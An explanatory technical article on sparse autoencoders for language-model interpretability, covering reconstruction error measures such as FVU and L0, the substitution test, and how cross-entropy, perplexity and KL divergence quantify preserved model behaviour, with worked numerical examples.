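# Reconstruction error and functional fidelity in sparse autoencoders: measuring preserved model behaviour with perplexity and KL divergence

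## Sparse autoencoders and the substitution test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, hope that each direction represents something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a tone. In practice, the rewriting always loses some information. To test whether this matters, researchers replace the original state with the rewritten one while the model is running and measure how much its predictions change. They call this substitution, or splicing.

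### Activations and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To compute these probabilities, the model represents each token in the text as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector.

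This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. The outputs of the sublayers are activations too, and researchers train SAEs on all of these. In *Gemma Scope*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the residual stream the bottleneck between layers, because anything an earlier layer computes can reach a later layer only through it.

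The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean much by themselves. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents far more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents superposition as the problem that SAEs address. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap causes little interference if only a few features are present at any one token. If this hypothesis is right, we can interpret an activation by finding the feature directions and working out which few are present.

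From here on, "feature" means a variable that the model itself supposedly represents and uses, and "latent" means one unit of the SAE's dictionary. Early papers used "feature" for both, but Lieberum and colleagues separated the terms because a latent may not match a feature.

### The autoencoder and its losses

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation of the input. An ordinary autoencoder uses a code shorter than its input. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a tool of discovery, contrasts this with an SAE, whose code can be longer than the input as long as only a few of its entries are nonzero.

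For an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ latents, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per latent, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one offset per latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The result, $f(x)$, is the sparse code, a vector of $M$ non-negative numbers in which $f_i$ is the activation strength of latent $i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction $d_i$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector. The reconstruction is therefore $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$, a sum with only a few non-zero terms. $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compared SAE designs on GPT-2 small, using 131,072 latents for activation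 vectors of 768 numbers.

The older way to get sparsity is a penalty. With $\sigma$ as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared error, summed over the $n$ coordinates. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all activation strengths, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty also shrinks every strength, including those of latents that should be strongly active. When Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents fixed and re-optimised only their strengths, the strengths in ReLU SAEs tended to increase and the reconstruction improved.

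The TopK rule avoids this by keeping the $K$ largest entries of the code and setting the others to zero, so the loss needs no penalty and is just $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. JumpReLU, used in *Gemma Scope*, learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. Its loss penalises the number of active latents, which, unlike in TopK, can vary from token to token.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, let $x = (3.1, 3.9)$, with no offsets and three latents whose directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, also serve as the encoder's rows. The encoder's scores are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With $K = 1$, only the third latent stays active, and the reconstruction is $4.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984)$. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is $(0.112, -0.084)$. Its squared length is 0.0196, against 24.82 for $x$, so representing the two coordinates with one latent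 value gives a relative squared error of less than 0.1%.

To train an SAE on a real model, researchers run the model over a large body of text, save the activations at the chosen site and fit the SAE to them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that established the method, used 5 to 50 million vectors. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. They shuffled the stored vectors, as is common. The SAE therefore receives each activation without the sentence around it or any information about how later layers will use it.

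### MSE, FVU and L0

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared error averaged over many tokens. Raw MSE is hard to compare across layers, because the typical length of an activation can vary over several orders of magnitude between sites. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial competitor that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

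$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean activation. Some papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU.

An FVU means little without some idea of where the variance lies, because a single direction can dominate the denominator. Many models have massive activations, a few coordinates with enormous values at certain tokens, and these can put nearly all the variance along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction well gets a very low FVU almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside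 the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the FVU on everything else is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported one. The effect is much weaker in some released SAEs. For *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor release for Gemma 3, they found a factor of about 2.1.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. TopK sets it directly, while the other designs reach it by adjusting the penalty. A low L0 makes the code readable, since a person can look through 20 active latents but not 2,000. But using fewer latents increases the reconstruction error. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that for JumpReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the MSE in raw units was 3.34 at an L0 of 19, 2.62 at 38, and 0.12 at 626. The last SAE is hardly sparse, because only about a quarter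 of its latents were ever active on the evaluation text, and more than half of those were active on an average token.

Nobody has found an obviously right point on this curve. The 2023 paper reported a smooth trade-off with no bend, and presented that as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. A wider dictionary lowers the error at a given L0, but Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly, by having a separate latent for every possible activation, and would reveal no structure.

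### Substitution, step by step

The test needs a trained SAE, the original model and some text. For an SAE on the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the procedure is:

1. Run the unmodified model on the text and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text, and stop after layer $\ell$ with the activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, one per token.
3. Encode each activation into its sparse code and decode the code into $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_T$.
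4. Put the reconstructions where the activations were, and let the remaining layers finish the forward pass with their weights unchanged.
5. Compare the new next-token probabilities with the recorded ones, or compare how well each set predicts the token that really came next.

Let $F$ be everything the model computes after layer $\ell$. The original prediction at position $t$ is $F(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, and the prediction after substitution is $F(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_t)$. Any difference between the two predictions comes from the reconstruction errors, because nothing else has changed.

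The formula also covers the case where the experimenter replaces only the activation at position $s$. Predictions before $s$ do not change, because attention only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The error affects the prediction at $s$ directly and affects later predictions only to the extent that attention carries it forward. Replacing one activation therefore isolates the effect of a single error. The standard test replaces the activations at all positions, so each prediction depends on the combined errors at its own position and every earlier one.

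So both the choice of text and its length matter. Lieberum and colleagues averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that the reconstruction error starts near zero and rises steeply over the first few tokens of a sequence. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly. Special tokens also need care, and Lieberum and colleagues excluded padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens from their averages. The first position in particular can distort an FVU. Delisle and Tan found that excluding it in Llama-3.1-8B cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

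The result also depends on where the substitution is made. When an experimenter replaces the output of one MLP or attention sublayer, the rest of the residual stream is unchanged, so even a sizeable error is small relative to the whole. Replacing the residual stream itself leaves no unchanged part to dilute the error. Lieberum and colleagues offer this as the likely reason why their residual-stream SAEs did more damage than their sublayer SAEs at roughly comparable FVU, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, saw the same on Gemma 3. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, He and colleagues found that SAEs on attention outputs preserved performance worst. The sites do not match exactly, since the Gemma SAEs take the attention output before its final linear map and the Qwen SAEs take it after.

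Substituting at several layers at once harms the model's predictions much more than substituting at one, so a good result at a single layer doesn't guarantee a good result across several. The first SAE's error alters the input to the layers above, so the second SAE has to encode activations unlike those it trained on, and then adds its own error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that inserting five SAEs together raised the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts the actual next token, to almost 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A model that guessed evenly among 22,000 tokens would score about the same. This makes it hard to trace a computation through several layers in terms of latents. Earlier work of that kind kept the reconstruction errors in the calculation as extra terms, which made the circuits harder to interpret.

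### Trained on one quantity, judged by another

Karvonen (2025) writes in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that researchers usually train SAEs on squared error alone and then judge them mainly by the rise in cross-entropy after substitution. Training on squared error is practical because it needs only the stored activations. Some researchers instead train on the model's output, which requires running the language model at every step.

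Reconstruction error and the increase in cross-entropy tend to move together, but not in proportion. For the Gemma-2-2B SAEs above, substitution raised the cross-entropy by 0.579 nats per token at an L0 of 19, by 0.365 at 38 and by 0.007 at 626. Between the first two SAEs, the MSE fell by 22% while the increase in cross-entropy fell by 37%. He et al. found a larger mismatch on Qwen3. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained, averaged over layers, but generally improved the model's performance after substitution. Variance explained alone would have understated the benefit of the extra latents.

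*DLM-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to language models that fill in masked text instead of writing left to right. It distinguishes reconstruction fidelity, which is how well the SAE reproduces the activation, from functional fidelity, which is how closely the model's outputs after the substitution match its original outputs. Papers increasingly report both. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which uses SAEs to select training data, reports the FVU alongside the change in the model's predictions and the drop in how often its top prediction is correct.

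Functional fidelity matters more than reconstruction error for explaining a model. Suppose someone explains a model's refusal of a request by listing the latents active at that moment. The list describes $\hat{x}$, not $x$. If the model no longer refuses when it runs on $\hat{x}$, the refusal depended on something in the discarded error, and the explanation omits it. High fidelity doesn't guarantee a good explanation, however, since the infinitely wide SAE would preserve the output perfectly and explain nothing. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, treats a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, and McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus in 2025 on how to measure SAE quality reliably.

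Squared error penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. In the two-dimensional example, the error had length 0.14 and pointed along $(0.8, -0.6)$. Whether that error is harmless depends on how the later layers use that direction, which the SAE's training loss does not measure. The only way to find out is to run the rest of the model on the reconstruction, and this requires a measure of the distance between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones.

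## Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence as measures of output change

Papers on SAEs report the change in a model's predictions as a rise in cross-entropy, a rise in perplexity, or a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. The first two depend only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token, whereas KL divergence depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For each position $t$, let $P_t$ be the original model's next-token distribution, $Q_t$ the distribution after substitution, and $y_t$ the actual next token.

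### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The loss at position $t$ is $-\ln P_t(y_t)$. It is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it gave it one half, and 4.6 nats if it gave it one hundredth. The cross-entropy is the average loss over all $T$ positions, and the loss increase is the cross-entropy after substitution minus the cross-entropy before it:

$$L(P) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln P_t(y_t), \qquad \Delta L = L(Q) - L(P) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln \frac{P_t(y_t)}{Q_t(y_t)}.$$

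The subtraction matters because some text is much harder to predict than other text. A cross-entropy of 4 nats after substitution could mean a bad SAE on easy text or a nearly perfect one on hard text. Comparing the model's cross-entropy with and without the SAE on the same tokens removes most of that ambiguity.

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. A model that guessed evenly among 50 tokens would have a cross-entropy of $\ln 50$ and a perplexity of 50, so people often read perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Because the exponential turns sums into products,

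$$\text{PPL}(Q) = e^{L(P) + \Delta L} = \text{PPL}(P) \times e^{\Delta L}.$$

Substitution therefore multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$, whatever its starting value. In their study of massive activations, Delisle and Tan report a cross-entropy of 3.958 nats for GPT-2 and a loss increase of 0.081 nats for an SAE at a middle layer. This increase raises perplexity from 52.3 to about 56.7, or by 8.4%. For small changes, the percentage rise in perplexity is roughly 100 times the loss increase in nats. The approximation fails for large changes, since an increase of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by 2.7.

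Differences in perplexity are misleading when comparing models that differ in how well they predict text. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a much stronger model than GPT-2, Delisle and Tan report a cross-entropy of 2.510 nats and a loss increase of 0.115. Its perplexity rises from 12.3 to 13.8, or 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 points for GPT-2. But the loss increase per token is greater in Qwen, where perplexity rises by 12%.

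*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports an early result in this form. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40 on the Pile, a large public text collection. That is a factor of 1.6, or an increase in cross-entropy of 0.47 nats per token. The paper presents this as confirmation that the dictionaries failed to capture all the information in the layer's activations.

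That figure dates from 2023, and later SAEs for almost the same model did less damage. For layer 3 of a version of Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated text, Delisle and Tan report a loss increase of 0.176 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 1.19. Their SAE used the TopK rule, while the older one used an L1 penalty, and this may account for some of the improvement. The tests also used different layers and text, so we can't tell how much from these two results. Comparing raw perplexities would wrongly rank the older SAE as better. Delisle and Tan tested on short Wikipedia passages, where the unmodified model already has a perplexity of about 94. Substitution raises it to about 112, compared with 40 in the older result.

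Perplexity also depends on whether averaging comes before or after exponentiation. Suppose a model has a cross-entropy of 2 nats on one document and 4 nats on another of the same length. Its perplexity on the pair is $e^3$, or about 20. Averaging the two documents' perplexities instead gives about 31, because the harder document dominates the average. The rule that substitution multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta L}$ holds only if the cross-entropies are averaged before taking the exponential.

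### KL divergence

At one position, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The logarithm compares a token's old probability with its new one, and the factor $P(v)$ weights the comparison by how likely the original model thought the token. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Researchers usually average it over positions, as they do the loss.

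A made-up vocabulary of three tokens is enough to separate the measures. Let the original model predict $P = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ and let the model after substitution predict $Q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4)$. The second and third tokens have swapped probabilities. What this does to the loss depends on which token comes next in the text:

| Token that comes next | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) | Loss increase (nats) |
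| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Second | 0.916 | 2.303 | 1.386 |
| Third | 2.303 | 0.916 | −1.386 |

If the first token is the correct one, the loss increase is 0, so the substitution is perfect by that measure. The KL divergence, which doesn't depend on the correct token, is $0.5 \ln 1 + 0.4 \ln 4 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.3 \ln 4$, or about 0.416 nats.

Averaging the loss over many positions can hide large changes in the same way. If the second token is correct at one position and the third at another, the loss rises at one and falls by the same amount at the other, so the average increase is zero even though the predictions changed at both. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel, and a mean of zero guarantees that the predictions didn't change at any position.

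### When the two measures agree

Now suppose that the next token is itself a random draw from $P$. Half the time the loss increase in the example is 0, four times in ten it is 1.386, and one time in ten it is −1.386. The average is 0.416 nats, exactly the KL divergence. This is no accident of the numbers, since for any $P$ and $Q$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right] = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} = D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q).$$

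If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of next tokens, the loss increase would estimate the KL divergence, and the two would agree given enough text.

But people write the text, and the model only approximates what they write. Let $R$ be the true distribution of the next token in a given context. The expected loss increase is then

$$\sum_v R(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} = D_{\text{KL}}(R \,\Vert\, Q) - D_{\text{KL}}(R \,\Vert\, P).$$

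The right-hand side comes from writing $\ln \frac{P}{Q}$ as $\ln \frac{R}{Q} - \ln \frac{R}{P}$ and splitting the sum. The first term is the distance of the new predictions from the true distribution, and the second is the distance of the original predictions from it. So the loss increase measures how much worse the model has become at predicting text, while KL measures how much its predictions have changed.

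A substitution can change a model's predictions without making them worse. If the true frequencies in the example are $R = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$, the original predictions diverge from $R$ by 0.191 nats and the new ones by only 0.052. The expected loss falls by 0.139 nats, so the substitution has improved the model on this context, even though the KL divergence between the original and new predictions is still 0.416. Over a large body of ordinary text, the total loss should rise, because training has already pushed $P$ towards $R$ and most disturbances push it away again. Loss often falls, however, on individual tokens and under small interventions.

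Delisle and Tan found that removing small components from SAE reconstructions can lower the loss. For each of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most, they deleted only the part of its contribution that lay along the dominant direction of the activations, then summed the 50 changes in loss. The total was negative in three of nine models, and lowest in Gemma-2-9B, at −0.055 nats. These changes are relative to a model already running on the SAE's output, so they don't mean that replacing the original activations with that output improved any of the models.

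The equality holds again if researchers test on text sampled from the original model's full distribution. Each next token is then a draw from $P_t$, so the expected loss increase at every position is the KL divergence at that position. However, the test no longer covers text written by people.

The loss increase is noisier than KL even when their expected values are equal. In the three-token example with next tokens drawn from $P$, the loss increase at a single position has a standard deviation of 0.89 nats, more than twice its mean. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would take about 450 independent positions like this one. KL gives the mean, 0.416 nats, from a single position because its formula averages over every possible next token. On real text both quantities also vary from context to context, so KL still needs many positions, but it avoids the noise from sampling the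 next token.

Cross-entropy is simpler to record than KL divergence because it needs only one probability per position from each run, while KL needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a test with 17,558 predictions involves nearly 900 million probabilities from each run. Researchers can compute the divergence batch by batch without storing all the probabilities at once, but they need both distributions at the same time.

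### Choices that change the reported number

KL divergence usually depends on its direction, meaning whether the original model comes first, as in $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$, or the modified one does, as in $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$. The two directions are equal in the example above because $Q$ is $P$ with two entries swapped. If the original is again $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ but the substitution almost eliminates the third token, giving $(0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001)$, then $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ is 0.60 nats and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ is 0.11 nats.

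The gap grows as the third token's new probability shrinks. With the original model first, the divergence has no upper limit, because the weight on that token stays at 0.1 while the logarithm keeps growing. With the modified model first, the weight shrinks along with the probability, and the divergence never exceeds 0.112 nats. The original-first direction is therefore sensitive to possibilities the substitution removed, while the reverse direction is sensitive to possibilities it added.

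The formula in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* puts the modified model first and also uses a different reference distribution. The experiment used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model should name the recipient introduced earlier. The researchers made a second version of each sentence with another recipient and copied the strengths of chosen latents from the run on the second version into the run on the first. They then measured the KL divergence between the edited predictions and those on the second version, averaged over 50 examples. A low KL here means that the edit changed the model's answer as intended, whereas in a substitution test it means that the answer stayed the same.

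The edit also handled reconstruction error differently. It added only the differences between latent strengths to the original activation, so the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct stayed in place. If every latent were copied, the edited activation would equal the second version's reconstruction plus the first version's error, and the KL would still not reach zero unless the two versions' errors had the same effect. Consistent with this, dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty, which reconstruct less accurately, had a higher minimum KL.

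The mean alone does not show how the change is distributed across positions. If one SAE causes a KL of 0.1 nats at every position, and another causes none at 99% of positions and 10 nats at the rest, both have a mean of 0.1. The median and 99.9th percentile are both 0.1 for the first SAE, but 0 and 10 for the second. The mean may be enough to judge whether an SAE preserves ordinary next-word prediction, but it is a poor summary for studying a rare behaviour, which might fall entirely within the damaged 1%.

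Researchers also have to decide whether to sum or average over tokens, and they don't always state which they did. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) report KL divergences in the hundreds in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. Their method, RouteSAE, uses one SAE for several layers, with a small router that selects which layer's activation the SAE encodes. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with contexts of 512 tokens. The KL divergence fell from around 400 to 350 as L0 increased for two older designs, and stayed below 150 for TopK SAEs and RouteSAE.

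Shi and colleagues don't say how they aggregated the KL measurements, but these can hardly be averages in nats per token. If substitution made the model guess evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the KL would be at most $\ln 128{,}000$, or 11.8 nats. A confidently wrong model can exceed that, but an average of 400 nats would be 34 times as large. A sum over each 512-token context is more plausible. On that assumption, the older designs have a KL of between 0.68 and 0.78 nats per token, and TopK and RouteSAE have less than 0.3.

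This is easy to get wrong in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its KL function has a "batchmean" setting that divides the total by the size of the data's first dimension. If that dimension counts sequences, the result is summed over all the tokens in a sequence and is too large. The default setting divides by the number of vocabulary entries as well as the number of tokens, so its result is thousands of times too small. It is unknown whether either setting explains the RouteSAE numbers.

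Despite this uncertainty, the designs can still be compared if Shi and colleagues aggregated the results for all of them in the same way, but the tests also differ in which layers they alter. RouteSAE replaces the activation at whichever layer the router selects, while the TopK SAE always replaces layer 11. Shi and colleagues note that activations become harder to reconstruct with depth, so part of RouteSAE's lower KL could come from replacing activations at easier layers. One of their controls is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When they replaced the learned router with a random choice among the layers, the KL was higher than for either RouteSAE or TopK.

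Context length affects both the summed and the average KL. The sum grows as tokens are added, and the average changes because the errors vary with position. Delisle and Tan cut their passages at 128 tokens, but many were shorter, so 256 passages gave GPT-2 only 17,558 predictions, or about 69 each. They therefore measured their loss increase of 0.081 nats on short contexts, and a test on full pages could give a different figure.

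They also left out positions with no next token to predict and padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a common length. Counting the padding as positions with no change would have given an increase of about 0.04 nats for the same model and SAE.

A single position can have a large effect on the results. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's output changed when they removed each one, and checked how many of the top 50 also appeared in SAEs trained from other random starting points. The share was 5.5% when they computed the ranking from the cross-entropy at every position, and 70% when they left out the first position of each sequence and used the same SAEs. For rankings by KL, the figures were 4.9% and 80%. A reader who saw only the figures for all positions would conclude that the most important latents were almost all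 accidents of training.

### Which changes should count

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether an SAE should have to preserve the model's whole output distribution. The argument for using KL divergence is that an explanation of a model should cover what the model does, which is to assign a probability to every token. A reconstruction that changes the probabilities of other tokens but not that of the correct token changes the model's behaviour without increasing the cross-entropy loss.

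Critics reply that not every difference in the distribution is behaviour worth explaining. If the original model gives the correct token a much higher probability than the modified model does, the SAE has probably lost something the model had learned to compute. A shift in probability among incorrect tokens is harder to interpret. It may reflect something the model computes, or it may have no describable function and be only a by-product of a crowded vector space. An SAE that left out such noise would have a higher KL divergence but might describe the model better.

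KL already gives little weight to most of the vocabulary, which weakens this objection. A token whose probability doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 contributes less than a thousandth of a nat. A measure that squared the difference between log-probabilities would count that doubling as heavily as one from 0.3 to 0.6, so thousands of negligible tokens could outweigh the few that matter. The objection may still hold for differences among plausible tokens. If a model shifts some probability from "big" to "large", KL counts the change in full, though a researcher might reasonably not care about it.

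The critics' position handles the model's mistakes poorly, as some who hold it concede. Suppose the original model gives 90% to a wrong token, 5% to the right one and 5% to another wrong token, and the substitution swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The right token still has 5%, so the loss increase is zero, while the KL is about 2.5 nats. A researcher trying to explain the original mistake would be studying a reconstruction that no longer makes it. Safety researchers are often interested in cases where a model's output departs from what a person would have written, and the loss increase is least informative in those cases.

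Limited evidence suggests that KL is also more reliable in practice. In the GPT-2 experiment above, after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, the latents ranked highest by KL reappeared in other SAEs 80% of the time, compared with 70% for those ranked highest by cross-entropy. This would be expected if cross-entropy contains more sampling noise. But the experiment only ranked latents in one small model, and reappearing in another SAE doesn't prove that a latent matters to the model.

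Neither argument shows how much KL an SAE could cause through harmless noise alone. Measuring that requires a baseline, such as the KL that results from randomly perturbing the same activations. Even without a baseline, reporting both KL and loss increase on the same text is informative. They differ in expectation by $\sum_v (P(v) - R(v)) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, which is zero wherever the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A large KL with a small loss increase therefore points to contexts where the original model's probabilities already differed from the true frequencies. A researcher can inspect those positions to judge whether the lost predictions were worth explaining.

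## Why equal reconstruction errors can change the output by different amounts

The effect of a reconstruction error on the model's predictions depends on the error's direction as well as its length, because the later layers respond strongly to some changes in an activation and barely at all to others. For small errors, a single matrix gives the sensitivity in every direction, so we can work out when squared error should predict the KL divergence.

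### From an activation error to a KL divergence

Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation at one position only. The later layers turn it into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let $p$ be the vector of original probabilities, and let the substitution change the logit of token $v$ by $\delta_v$. The definition of KL divergence then gives, exactly,

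$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \ln \sum_v p_v \exp(\delta_v) - \sum_v p_v \delta_v.$$

If every logit rises by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the KL is zero. Only uneven changes matter. For small changes, we can replace $\exp(\delta_v)$ by $1 + \delta_v + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_v^2$ and expand the logarithm to second order. The linear terms cancel, leaving

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_v p_v \delta_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v p_v \delta_v\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,\delta.$$

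The bracketed term is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), a paper on language models that run with sparse activations, derives the same formula by differentiating the KL divergence. When the logits don't change, the KL divergence and its slope are both zero, so the second-order term is the first that can be nonzero. *FAdam* (2024) gives the equivalent proof for small changes to a model's parameters.

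The remaining step is from the activation to the logits. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives whose entry in row $v$ and column $i$ is the rate at which logit $v$ changes with coordinate $i$ of the activation. For a small reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, the logit changes are about $-Je$. The minus sign disappears in the square, so

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G\,e, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

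Squared error, $e^\top e$, is the same expression with $G$ replaced by the identity matrix and the factor of one half removed, so it weights all directions equally.

As a made-up example, let $G$ be a $2 \times 2$ diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 0.01. The errors $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ both have a squared length of 0.01. The first gives a KL of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.01 = 0.02$ nats and the second gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$ nats, a ratio of 400. An error along the second coordinate would need a length of 2, or 400 times the squared error, to produce the same KL as $(0.1, 0)$.

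The differences between directions come partly from $J$ and partly from $p$. Some changes to the activation hardly move any logit, and others move only the logits of low-probability tokens. Raising one token's logit by 0.1 gives a KL of about 0.00125 nats if the token has a probability of 0.5, and about 0.000005 nats if it has a probability of 0.001.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, use $G$ to define distances between activations by their effect on predictions. Two activations can be close by ordinary distance but far apart by this one, or the reverse. They point out that SAEs minimise ordinary distance, which need not preserve the distance defined by $G$. This argument is theoretical. Their experiments cover 844 SAEs at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, but use only ordinary distances and never compute $G$.

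Computing $G$ in full takes a lot of compute, because it is different in every context and, for GPT-2 small, has 768 rows and 768 columns. The KL estimate for a particular error needs only $Je$, but this requires a pass through the later layers, so a researcher might as well run the substitution itself. The formula is more useful for reasoning about averages. Let $C$ be the average of $ee^\top$ over many tokens, which gives the size of the errors in each direction. If the errors are unrelated to the contexts' sensitivities, the average KL is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{tr}(\bar{G}C)$, where $\bar{G}$ is the average of $G$, while the average squared error is $\text{tr}(C)$. If a better SAE makes all the errors smaller but leaves their distribution over directions unchanged, $C$ shrinks by a constant factor, and KL and squared error shrink by the same factor. Squared error is therefore a good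 proxy for KL as long as that distribution stays fixed, even if the model is far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula drops every term beyond the second order, which matters once the logits change by more than about 1. Suppose the substitution changes only the logit of a token with an original probability of 0.01:

| Change in the logit | Exact KL (nats) | Quadratic approximation (nats) |
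| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 | 0.000051 | 0.000050 |
| +5 | 0.856 | 0.124 |
| −5 | 0.040 | 0.124 |

For large changes, the approximation is several times too low in one direction and several times too high in the other. It also gives the same value for $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that the two share the same quadratic term and differ only in higher-order terms. Researchers can therefore test the approximation by computing both divergences on the same text. If the averages clearly differ, the errors are too large for the formula. Matching averages are weaker evidence that the formula applies, since the two divergences can also coincide when the changes are large.

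The logits may also respond nonlinearly to the activation. $J$ describes the later layers at the original activation, but attention patterns can shift as the activation changes, and normalisation layers rescale the whole vector. An error in a direction where $G$ is zero has no effect on the output to second order, but a large enough error in that direction can still change it.

The derivation also assumed a single replaced activation, whereas the standard test replaces all of them. The error vector in the approximation must then combine the errors at all earlier positions, and $G$ must include terms that link pairs of positions. The joint KL of errors at two positions is four times that of either one if they change the logits in exactly the same way, and zero if they change them in opposite ways. Squared error adds up over positions, so it is the same in both cases.

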